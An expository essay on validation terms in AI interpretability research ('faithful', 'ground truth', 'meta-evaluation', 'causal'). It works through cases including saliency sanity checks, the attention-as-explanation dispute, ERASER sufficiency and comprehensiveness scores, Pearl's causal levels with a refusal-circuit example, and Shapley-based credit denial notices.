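# How validation terms in AI interpretability papers compare with the evidence behind them

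## What interpretability papers claim and what would support the claim

Interpretability research tries to explain why AI models behave as they do. Most of these models are neural networks, which compute their outputs through many steps of arithmetic, using numbers (the parameters) that are set by training on examples. Developers choose the training procedure, but nobody writes down what the network learns, so a model may translate a contract or reject a loan application without anyone knowing how it reached the result. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for explanations in the network's parts and how they interact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that branch, reserves the word "mechanistic" for work that studies a model's internals and also intervenes on them.

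Such explanations are hard to check because nobody has the correct one to compare them with. Researchers therefore run a test and report that the explanation is "faithful" or matches the "ground truth", that its metric has passed a "meta-evaluation", or that the finding is "causal". Much of the argument in the field is about whether the tests justify these terms.

### The main tools

Interpretability papers usually study language models. A language model splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and these intermediate numbers are called activations. The model then outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Layers contain smaller parts, such as neurons and attention heads, which move information between positions in the text.

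Feature attribution scores each part of an input, such as a word in a prompt or a pixel in an image, by how much it mattered to one output. Researchers usually show the scores as a heat map. To build a probe, they record a model's activations for many labelled sentences and train a simple classifier to recover the labels from those activations. If the classifier succeeds on sentences outside its training set, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract.

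Ablation removes part of a model, for example by setting its activations to zero or to their average over a dataset, to see what the model can no longer do. Activation patching replaces the activations with those from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. They then run the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one layer's activations with the saved ones, and check how far the scores of "Rome" and "Paris" have moved. They repeat this for every other layer. Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, a large shift points to the parts that deal with the landmark. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt instead of the Louvre prompt would pick out the parts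 that deal with language. Ablation doesn't let the researcher isolate one difference in this way, because the deleted activations may have carried information about the landmark, the language and much else.

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that researchers claim produces some behaviour. They usually find it by patching or ablating many parts in turn. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

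### Words with two readings

The complaint that interpretability papers use words loosely goes back at least to Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Papers of the time often called a model interpretable without saying what that meant. Some researchers wanted users to trust the model, while others hoped to learn about causes in the world or to check decisions for discrimination. They also used the word for different properties. Some meant transparency, which could mean that a person can step through the whole calculation, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or only that the training algorithm behaves predictably. Others meant explanations produced after the fact, which may not show how the model works. Linear models have more predictable training algorithms than deep networks, but nobody can step through a linear model with enough heavily engineered inputs, so the common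 claim that linear models are more interpretable depends on the definition. Lipton asked that any claim of interpretability choose one definition and give evidence that the model meets it.

Two years later, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, extended the complaint to machine learning as a whole. They argued that some technical terms carry everyday connotations that nobody has justified, as when "reading comprehension" is used to mean accuracy on a particular dataset. They also criticised authors for stretching terms that once had a precise meaning and for relying on what Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, which combine several meanings; "interpretability" is one of their examples. They objected as well to speculation presented as explanation. The paper that introduced batch normalisation, a training technique, attributed the technique's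 success to reduced "internal covariate shift" without saying how to measure the shift, and later papers treated this explanation as well known. Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledged these faults in their own papers. They did not count cases, so their essay shows that the habits exist in respected work but not how common they are.

Validation terms for explanations are ambiguous in the same way. A test can often support the weaker meaning of each term, but a reader may assume the stronger one.

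| Term | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The explanation agrees with the model's behaviour under a stated test | The explanation matches the computation that produced the output |
| Plausible | People find the explanation convincing | People's approval is a sign that the explanation is right |
| Ground truth | A reference answer that people wrote or another method supplied | The model's actual reasons, known independently of the method under test |
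| Meta-evaluation | The metric gives stable and consistent scores | The metric measures faithfulness |
| Causal | Changing this part changed the output in the tests | This part is how the model produces the behaviour |

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reasoned) from its plausibility (whether it convinces people), a distinction that papers in 2026 still cite. They warn that a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but wrong explanation of it, may be worse off than a judge who sees no explanation. People can't judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because they would already have to know how the model reasoned, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Usefulness doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi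 and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words are highlighted and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting is unrelated to the model's reasons.

Faithfulness is harder to define. The usual definition appeals to the model's "reasoning process", and Jacovi and Goldberg asked what that process is and how two of them could be compared. They found no agreed formal definition, only tests that differed from paper to paper. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as something researchers assess through proxies with differing assumptions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) adopts an explicitly weak definition, under which a faithful explanation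 should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires, among other conditions, that a faithful explanation predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance. Experiments can test whether an explanation meets either definition, but meeting one doesn't establish that the explanation matches the model's reasoning process, because two networks can respond alike while computing differently.

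Tests of faithfulness can disagree even when they all use weak readings of the word. An explanation that consists of a few words picked from the input may mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words alone would be enough for it. In a film review that contains "wonderful" twice, one "wonderful" may be enough for a positive prediction even though deleting it changes nothing. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that tests built on these two meanings can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that "faithfulness" is incompletely specified and that the use of the explanation should decide which test applies. That is reasonable for tests that alter the input and observe the output, the only kind they analyse, but a claim about the computation inside the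 network needs other evidence.

"Ground truth" has a similarly wide range of meanings. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) argues by analogy with prediction error that computing an explanation's error requires the correct explanation, which only perfect knowledge of the model would supply. Papers often use the term for something weaker. Lipton described a game-playing program whose verbal explanations came from a second model, which researchers had trained on "ground truth" explanations by human players. Those texts accurately recorded what people had said about their own play, but they were not evidence of why the program moved as it did.

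When the correct explanation is unavailable, researchers test the metrics themselves, which is called meta-evaluation. A metric may be stable when the experimenter repeats the measurement or slightly changes the input. But as Shanklin and colleagues point out, measuring a quantity reliably does not show that it was the right quantity to measure.

### Pearl's three levels and the refusal example

Claims that use the word "causal" can be checked against a scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He sorted causal questions into three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual) and argued that evidence from one level does not answer questions on the level above. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the scale to the inside of language models. Its running example is finding what in the network makes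 a model refuse some harmful requests and comply with others.

Association means that two things vary together. To test whether a layer's activations are associated with refusal, the researcher collects prompts, records whether the model refused (y = 1) or complied (y = 0) and the layer's activations h, and checks whether h helps predict refusal, i.e. whether p(y | h) ≠ p(y). If a probe can predict refusal from h, this supports the claim that refusal is decodable from this layer. It does not support "the model represents refusal here" or "this layer computes refusal", because an earlier layer may have encoded something else about the prompt that drives both the activations and the refusal.

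A linear probe on BERT, an early language model, identifies parts of speech with over 97% accuracy, and researchers have taken this to mean that BERT encodes grammar. Joshi and colleagues describe two later findings that weaken this inference. Probes of similar capacity can also learn random labels with no linguistic content. And when researchers removed the information that the part-of-speech probes had used, BERT predicted words almost as well as before, which suggests that it made little use of that information.

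In an intervention, the researcher replaces the layer's activations with a chosen value h̃, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares the refusal rate with the usual one. In Pearl's notation, where "do" marks the replacement, this compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y). A difference is evidence that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying) outside the test set.

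A counterfactual question concerns one case that has already happened. For example, if a jailbreak x₀ produced activations h₀ and the model complied, the question is what change to h₀ would have made it refuse. The answer covers only that run, and applying it to other prompts requires a further model of how the network's variables depend on one another. Pearl's method has three steps: infer the background conditions that explain the observed case, make the change, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed. According to Joshi and colleagues, ordinary patching performs only the second step, making the change.

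The boundary between intervention and counterfactual is less clear inside a network than the scale suggests. A doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, but a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and read the output. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in such models as open. The boundary between probing and intervention is firmer, since no amount of probing amounts to an intervention. Papers can still blur both boundaries through the choice of a verb or an article. They may say that a model "encodes" a concept that a probe can decode, or call a set of parts "the circuit" because removing them has an effect. About half of the claims in a pilot sample by Joshi and colleagues could be read as blurring the boundaries in this way.

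### Why validation is not identification

Even at the right level, several explanations may fit the evidence. Evidence *identifies* an explanation when, given stated assumptions, it rules out the rivals. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. A magnet will distinguish them, but looking at them or weighing them will not, however precise the measurements. Hypotheses that the available tests cannot distinguish form an equivalence class, and a good score on those tests supports all of them equally.

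Two sparse autoencoders can have the same reconstruction error but different features. An encoder r turns activations x into features, and a decoder q turns the features back into activations, giving the reconstruction q(r(x)). Suppose a reversible transformation a that mixes the features is added to the decoder and undone in the encoder. The new reconstruction is q(a(a⁻¹(r(x)))), which equals q(r(x)). The error is therefore identical, though one version may have separate features for speech and music where the other has two mixtures of them. Training also rewards using few features at a time, which excludes many of the mixtures, but Joshi and colleagues note that several sparse solutions can still score about equally well.

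Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that "validation is not identification." A validation score measures what changed under a test, but claiming that a particular mechanism was responsible also requires reasons to exclude the alternatives.

For example, a network could have two redundant pathways for refusing harmful prompts. Parts A and B each switch on when a prompt is harmful, and the output part C produces a refusal if A or B is on. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss this general pattern as an OR gate.

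| Run | A | B | Output of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | on | on | refusal |
| Harmless prompt | off | off | answer |
| Harmless prompt, A copied from the harmful run | on | off | refusal |
| Harmful prompt, A switched off | off | on | refusal |
| Harmful prompt, A and B switched off | off | off | answer |

Copying A into the harmless run causes a refusal, so a patching study would show that A is sufficient. An ablation study would show that A is unnecessary, because the model still refuses when A is switched off in the harmful run. Both results are correct. A researcher who started with A could publish "A and C" as the refusal circuit and validate it by switching off everything else, including B, since the model would still refuse every harmful prompt. A colleague who started with B could publish "B and C" with the same perfect score. If someone then disabled A, believing it was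 the refusal mechanism, the model would still refuse. Only the last row of the table, where A and B are both switched off, shows that refusal depends on the pair.

If C needed both A and B to be on, the results would reverse. Switching off either part would stop the refusal, and copying either one alone into the harmless run would do nothing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) contains a theorem that, without further assumptions, neither the effect of a patch nor the effect of an ablation limits the other. The patch's effect depends on the contrast a part carries between the two prompts, while the ablation's effect depends on what the part contributes in a single run.

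Real language models contain backups. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that normally don't contribute to a task but take over when a researcher ablates the head that performs it. The takeover is usually partial. In one study, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, leaving about 30% for the ablation to detect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) concludes that partial repair seldom hides the few most important parts, because they matter so much more than the rest. But it also reports that repair is complete or even excessive in certain situations, and that parts of moderate importance may be misclassified. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) concludes that a part's importance can depend on which other parts are missing, so testing parts one at a time may leave redundant paths out of the circuit entirely.

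Averaging over examples can also hide rival explanations. Circuit studies usually report one circuit per task, which assumes that the model handles every example the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on different variants of one task can share few connections and transfer poorly between variants.

The most direct evidence of competing explanations comes from networks small enough to search exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on simple logical functions and enumerated the candidate explanations. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit admitted several interpretations, and more than one algorithm passed the causal tests for matching the network. Passing the field's own tests therefore did not single out one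 explanation, even though the researchers could inspect every candidate. Enumerating the candidates isn't possible in a large language model, so the number of explanations that would pass there is unknown.

The evidence needed to support a claim depends on the tool, and Lin and Liu list the assumptions that each tool requires. Circuit claims based on patching require that the chosen parts cover all the causal pathways and that the patch does not activate a dormant one. Causal claims about individual autoencoder features require that the dictionary match the features the model uses. When ablating a probed concept has no effect, the concept may be irrelevant, or the ablation may have missed some of the places where the model represents it. Economists who claim a causal effect from data state such assumptions at the outset. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same, test at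 least one assumption, and explain what changes if it fails.

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs any of this. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for a pragmatic view, in which a method is judged by whether it succeeds at well-chosen practical tasks, whether or not it reveals the true mechanism. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task is informative only if it carries over to the situations that matter, and that steering methods and probes have repeatedly failed when the inputs changed. Their reply is strong against any method meant to work on unfamiliar prompts, but weaker against a tool used only where it has been tested, as long as the paper claims no more than that. Lin and Liu also allow for narrower claims, since they require stated assumptions only from papers that use causal vocabulary.

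## Faithfulness scores for explanations of single predictions

Circuit studies try to describe how a model handles a whole task, while an older line of work explains single outputs, such as why a model classified a review as negative or a photograph as showing a bird. The explanation is usually a heat map over the input or a rationale, which is a short selection of words that supposedly supports the prediction. The usual term of praise for these explanations is "faithful".

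Jacovi and Goldberg trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 paper. When they wrote in early 2020, other authors were still using "fidelity", "accountability", "transparency" or "descriptive accuracy" for more or less the same property, and most papers didn't name the property they were testing. Later that year, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) wrote in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that language-processing researchers had settled on faithfulness as the key property of a good interpretation. Meanwhile, two sets of experiments had suggested that popular explanations could look right but have little to do with the model.

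### Saliency maps and randomised networks

A saliency map is a heat map over the pixels of an image. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the score of the predicted class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other methods modify the gradient to get cleaner maps. For example, guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network. Researchers often judged these methods by how good the maps looked.

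In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model they are supposed to explain. They replaced the learned parameters of a trained image classifier with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps at each stage. A map that explains what the network learned should change as those parameters are replaced. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those from a network trained on the correct ones. If an explanation of diagnoses from CT scans stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it does not explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

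Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps did not change, however much of the network was random. Methods that roughly multiply the gradient by the input had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, stopped correlating with the original map almost at once. Such a map keeps the structure of the image whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no trained model, and its pictures were strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

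Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. A map that ignores the model's parameters can't help debug the model, but a map that responds to the parameters may still misrepresent how the model uses them. Adebayo and colleagues offered the tests as a way to rule out methods for particular tasks, and said they were not judging existing methods.

Whether a method fails the check also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check on purpose-built tasks in which each picture contained more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and only one determined the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed this version, so it gave no reason to prefer one over the other. The original result may partly reflect the use of photographs with a single prominent object, where a map that traces edges will look right for almost any network.

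### The dispute over attention

Many language models of the time computed an attention weight for each input word, which determined how much that word's representation contributed to the result. The weights were available for every prediction without extra computation, and papers often presented them as showing which words mattered.

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should produce different predictions. The main experiments used recurrent networks, which read a text in order and mix information between words.

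Attention and gradients agreed only weakly. Their rank correlation averaged 0.37 on film reviews, where 1 is perfect agreement, and about 0.1 on a task that separates hockey posts from baseball posts. In a simpler network that averages the words without first mixing information between them, both correlations were about 0.65.

For the second property, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. They often found them. In one negative film review, the model attended to "waste", which looks like a sensible reason for the prediction. Weights concentrated on other words, including "was", gave practically the same output, and shuffling the weights at random changed it by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argued that showing either heat map as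 the reason for the prediction is misleading, because both fit it equally well. An exception was the hospital notes of diabetic patients, where a few telltale words seem to decide the prediction and moving attention away from them did change it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the search for alternative attention weights. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so weights that an experimenter inserts by hand, separately for each text, may be ones that no trained network would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had required attention to provide the only explanation of a prediction, when it can provide one of several and finding a second doesn't falsify the first.

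Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests of their own. They first gave every word the same weight. On the two news tasks this barely lowered performance (in one, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.964 to 0.960), so those datasets could not provide evidence about attention. Next they retrained the network from different random starting points to see how much attention varied from this alone. It varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there are weaker evidence. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete networks to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. These networks succeeded, but their weights could not move as far from the original's as in the earlier experiment.

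The final test used the weights in a much simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the original attention weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, and 0.503 with weights from the imitating network. The order was the same for film reviews. On a fourth task, classifying anaemia, the imitating network's weights did as well as the original ones.

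The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that networks with different attention can make the same predictions, and they thought this should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". They defended the weaker claim that trained attention weights contain meaningful information about which words matter. Jain and Wallace required a unique explanation, which is close to what the previous section called identification. Attention doesn't meet that requirement on several of these tasks, but it mostly passes the test of being useful to another model.

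### What "faithful" leaves open

Jacovi and Goldberg's first paper looked for the assumptions behind such tests and found three:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently.

Jacovi and Goldberg placed Jain and Wallace's experiments mainly under the second assumption and Wiegreffe and Pinter's under the first. Tests that delete words rely on the third. Jacovi and Goldberg did not endorse any of the assumptions, and it is doubtful that any of them holds in general. The third assumption fails whenever words interact, as "not" and "good" do in "not good".

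They also thought the attention dispute was typical of an unproductive habit of looking for counterexamples. Critics will always find them, because every explanation simplifies and so will be wrong about some inputs. They wanted researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input, and whether that is enough for the purpose, not just whether it is faithful. They argued that tests should not use human-written answers as the standard, because an explanation of a wrong prediction has to be able to reveal bad reasons. They also held that designers who call a model "inherently interpretable" should have to test that claim too.

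The second paper applied this last point to a design that was supposed to guarantee faithfulness. One network, the selector, picks some words from the text, and another, the predictor, receives only those words. Researchers accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor had no other input. But the selector could make the decision itself and signal it through its choice of words, say by selecting the beginning of the text for one class and the end for the other. To check for such a signal, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict the system's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews it scored 69% for one system and 54% for another, where guessing would give 50%. The design allows the predictor to use these positions, though, as they acknowledge, the result doesn't prove that it did.

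In such a case, the highlighted words would be faithful in the accepted sense but would mislead a reader who assumes that the model used their meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They added a second condition, that the model's decision process must fit what people take the explanation to mean.

### Three scores and a worked example

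DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets, defined two scores that later papers have used widely. Let s(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the full input x, and let R be the rationale. Then

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R deleted)

If the rationale contains enough information for the prediction, the model should be nearly as confident when it sees only the rationale, so a *low* sufficiency score is good. If the prediction depended on the rationale, confidence should fall when the rationale is removed, so a *high* comprehensiveness score is good.

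Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and two methods propose different rationales, P and Q.

| Rationale | Score alone | Score with it deleted | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

P scores better on sufficiency and Q on comprehensiveness. The numbers could come from a review that praises the film in one sentence (P) and then lists several faults, each followed by a phrase such as "but it hardly matters" (Q). The model gives a positive verdict from the praise alone, and still gives one when only the praise is removed. The dismissive phrases are weak evidence on their own, but deleting them leaves the faults unqualified and turns the verdict negative. Both rationales give the reader accurate information about the model.

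Infidelity, which *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced, applies to explanations that give every feature a number. It treats those numbers as a forecast of how far the score will fall when the input changes:

infidelity = E[(φᵀI − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

Here φ is the list of attributions, I is a random change to the input, and E is the average over many changes. The first term, φᵀI, is the predicted fall in the score, and the bracket is the observed fall. Suppose the only changes to the film review are deleting P and deleting Q, with equal probability. Deleting P lowers the score by 0.10, and deleting Q lowers it by 0.70. An attribution whose values add up to 0.10 over the words in P and 0.70 over those in Q has an infidelity of zero. One that gives P 0.50 and Q 0.30 is off by 0.40 each time, so its infidelity is 0.40², or 0.16.

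The score depends on which changes to the input the experimenter chooses. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* shows that many attribution methods can be viewed as minimising infidelity, each for its own kind of change. A method can therefore score best simply because the evaluation uses the kind of change for which it minimises infidelity. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey of the properties that researchers want from explanations, similarly concludes that faithfulness metrics for attributions in general differ in how they alter the input and how they measure the response.

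DeYoung and colleagues also measured how well explanations matched the words people had marked as evidence. These are their results for one model on film reviews, with the two faithfulness scores averaged over rationales of different lengths.

| Source of the word scores | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
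| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Among the three real methods, LIME agreed least with people but did best on both faithfulness scores, so plausibility and measured faithfulness diverged in practice as well as in theory. However, LIME has an advantage on these scores because it alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the outputs, which is close to what the two scores measure. On a dataset of commonsense questions, attention was barely better than random on comprehensiveness (0.080 against 0.072).

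DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and did not claim that their metrics were the best. They wanted readers to treat the benchmark's leaderboard as a "results board".

### Deletion creates unnatural inputs

All these tests can make the model process texts nobody would write. A review without its key words may be ungrammatical, and a rationale on its own may be three disconnected words. Training data contains few such texts, so the model's confidence may fall because the text is strange rather than because the deleted words mattered. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, add that a model probably doesn't process a fragment the same way as the full sentence, in which case its response to the fragment is weak evidence about the original prediction.

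Comparing with random deletions is a partial safeguard, since random deletions also produce strange texts. But deleting a verb damages a sentence more than deleting "the", so a method that selects verbs could score higher because of that damage.

Zhao and Aletras proposed a gentler test that blanks out a random part of each word's internal representation instead of removing whole words. For comprehensiveness, they blank out a larger part of the words that the explanation ranks as more important, and for sufficiency they keep a larger part of those words. In their experiments, the new scores distinguished real explanations from random ones better than the old scores did. The rankings of attribution methods also changed, with DeepLift, one of five methods compared, coming first under the new comprehensiveness score and near the bottom under the old one.

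Another option is to train the model on inputs with parts missing. A procedure called ROAR retrains the model after removing features, but its results describe the retrained model rather than the one that made the prediction. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs' Steerling-8B is trained from the start to fill in masked words, and so acquires a representation of "no information at this position". This largely answers the objection for models trained this way. It doesn't help with existing models trained differently, and it leaves open whether to choose P or Q.

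### Why the scores disagree

The film review needed some contrivance, but disagreement doesn't. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features in which adding a feature never lowers the score, and sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity each pick a different explanation as the best of three. To show where such disagreements come from, they write every score in the same form:

faithfulness of e = A[ℓ(ω)], with comparisons ω drawn from ν

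In this notation, e is the explanation, ν is the distribution of altered inputs to compare with the original, ℓ is the rule for assessing the model's response to each altered input, and A combines the assessments into one number. The paper rewrites eight published criteria in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

| Criterion | Comparison | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
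| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | A smaller fall in the score is better | Average (of one comparison) |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | A larger fall is better | Average (of one comparison) |
| Infidelity | Randomly changed inputs | A smaller squared gap between predicted and observed fall is better | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random sets of features replaced | Pair the observed fall with the set's total attribution | Correlation |

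Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness scores disagree because researchers share a general idea of faithfulness but fill in its details differently. Researchers don't hold rival theories, they say, because all eight criteria test an explanation against the model's outputs. Measurement error can't be the main cause either, because the criteria define different quantities even when everyone computes them perfectly. Shanklin and colleagues also argue, independently of the eight examples, that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy and that only a definite claim can be accurate. A list of highlighted words isn't a definite claim until its use determines whether the words are supposed to be necessary or sufficient for the prediction.

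The last argument is convincing, but the evidence against rival theories is weaker than it looks. The framework admits only criteria that compare the model's outputs on different inputs, so the eight were bound to share that standard. One rival theory is that a faithful explanation must match the computation inside the network. The tests for circuits alter the network itself, so they fall outside the framework. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales.

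### Reasons for refusing credit

The case study comes from American law, which requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. These reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for generating them from a machine-learning model, and the bank later applied for a patent. The procedure compares the applicant with a reference profile that would have been approved. It switches factors from the reference values to the applicant's values in every possible order and averages the effect of each factor. This average is the factor's Shapley value, and the procedure reports the factors with the largest ones.

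Shanklin and colleagues show that this ranks possible notices exactly as a version of faithfulness correlation would. They then ask which of its choices the legal setting supports. The setting gives some guidance on the reference profile. The official interpretation of the rules lists comparison with applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark as one acceptable method, and applicants who want to improve need to know where they fell short of that mark. Both points favour a reference close to the passing mark. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile.

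Factors that interact are harder to deal with. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the estimated risk by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure divides the 4 points equally, so each interacting factor gets 2, and a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors alone would lower the estimated risk by 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

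Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but could leave out factors that matter. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. The same problem occurs with the redundant refusal pathways in the previous section. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open and say that whoever uses the procedure must justify their choice.

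### Whether an unqualified "faithful" is defensible

If faithfulness leaves these choices open, researchers who report sufficiency and researchers who report comprehensiveness can both be doing sound work, and a critic can't refute one merely by citing the other. But this also makes the word harder to defend when used alone. "Our explanations are faithful" has no definite meaning until researchers say which claim they tested, and readers will supply their own, probably the strong one about the model's reasoning. In the film-review example, each method's inventors could truthfully call it more faithful than the other, and could choose the score after seeing the results. Reporting degrees of faithfulness doesn't solve the problem, because Q's scores of 0.40 and 0.70 measure two different properties.

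"Faithful" in a title or abstract may be shorthand for scores that the paper defines later. This is reasonable when an explanation beats its rivals on every score a reader might have in mind. LIME came close to that on film reviews, at least among tests that delete words. When the scores conflict, though, the shorthand hides the conflict, and a plain description takes only a few more words, such as "deleting these words lowers the predicted probability from 0.90 to 0.20". The difference matters to the rejected applicant. If the lender has misreported how much credit they use, a notice based on the effect of correcting each factor would point them to the error, while one based on Shapley values would lead them to check their late payments.

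## Meta-evaluation and the search for a ground truth

When faithfulness scores conflict, a researcher has to decide which one to trust. They could test a score by checking whether it correctly ranks explanations whose accuracy is already clear, but nobody has such explanations for a network trained in the usual way. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* calls this the Challenge of Unverifiability, meaning that researchers who can't verify a heat map can't verify a metric's score for it either.

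Some meta-evaluations therefore test only whether a metric behaves consistently, which doesn't require a correct explanation. Others use explanations that are very likely to be good or bad, or models whose workings the researchers chose in advance. All three approaches are described as evaluating the metric, but they can support quite different conclusions.

### Tests of consistency

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed from psychological testing the distinction between a test's validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to) and its reliability (whether it gives consistent results). Reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. Tomsett and colleagues couldn't test validity without the true heat maps, so they tested reliability.

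The study compared four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 test images, using one network that sorted small colour photographs into ten classes with 86% accuracy. One metric replaces pixels in order, starting with those the heat map marks as most relevant, and measures how far the network's confidence falls, which should be steeply if the map is good. A variant starts with the least relevant pixels, so a good map should produce a shallow fall. Another metric replaces single pixels and correlates each change in confidence with the pixel's marked relevance.

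To see whether a metric ranked the saliency methods in the same order from image to image, Tomsett and colleagues computed Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means the ranking is the same for every image, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often consider rankings unreliable when the value is below 0.65. The highest value in the study was 0.48, which dropped to 0.37 without the edge detector, because the edge detector was easier to rank consistently than the real methods. The correlation metric never exceeded 0.18. The saliency method with the best average score could therefore easily produce one of the worse maps for the next image.

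The rankings also depended on details that papers often leave unexplained. Multiplying the gradient by the input came first when the replaced pixels took the dataset's average colour, but SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, came first when they took random colours. Replacing the least relevant pixels first reversed the order and put the edge detector, which doesn't use the network, among the best methods. An edge map marks large areas of even colour as irrelevant, and painting over those areas removes little that a classifier needs.

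Tomsett and colleagues stressed that these results came from one model and one task. The results show that such metrics *can* be unreliable, and the researchers recommend repeating the checks for each new model and dataset. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts two of the checks to compare metrics.

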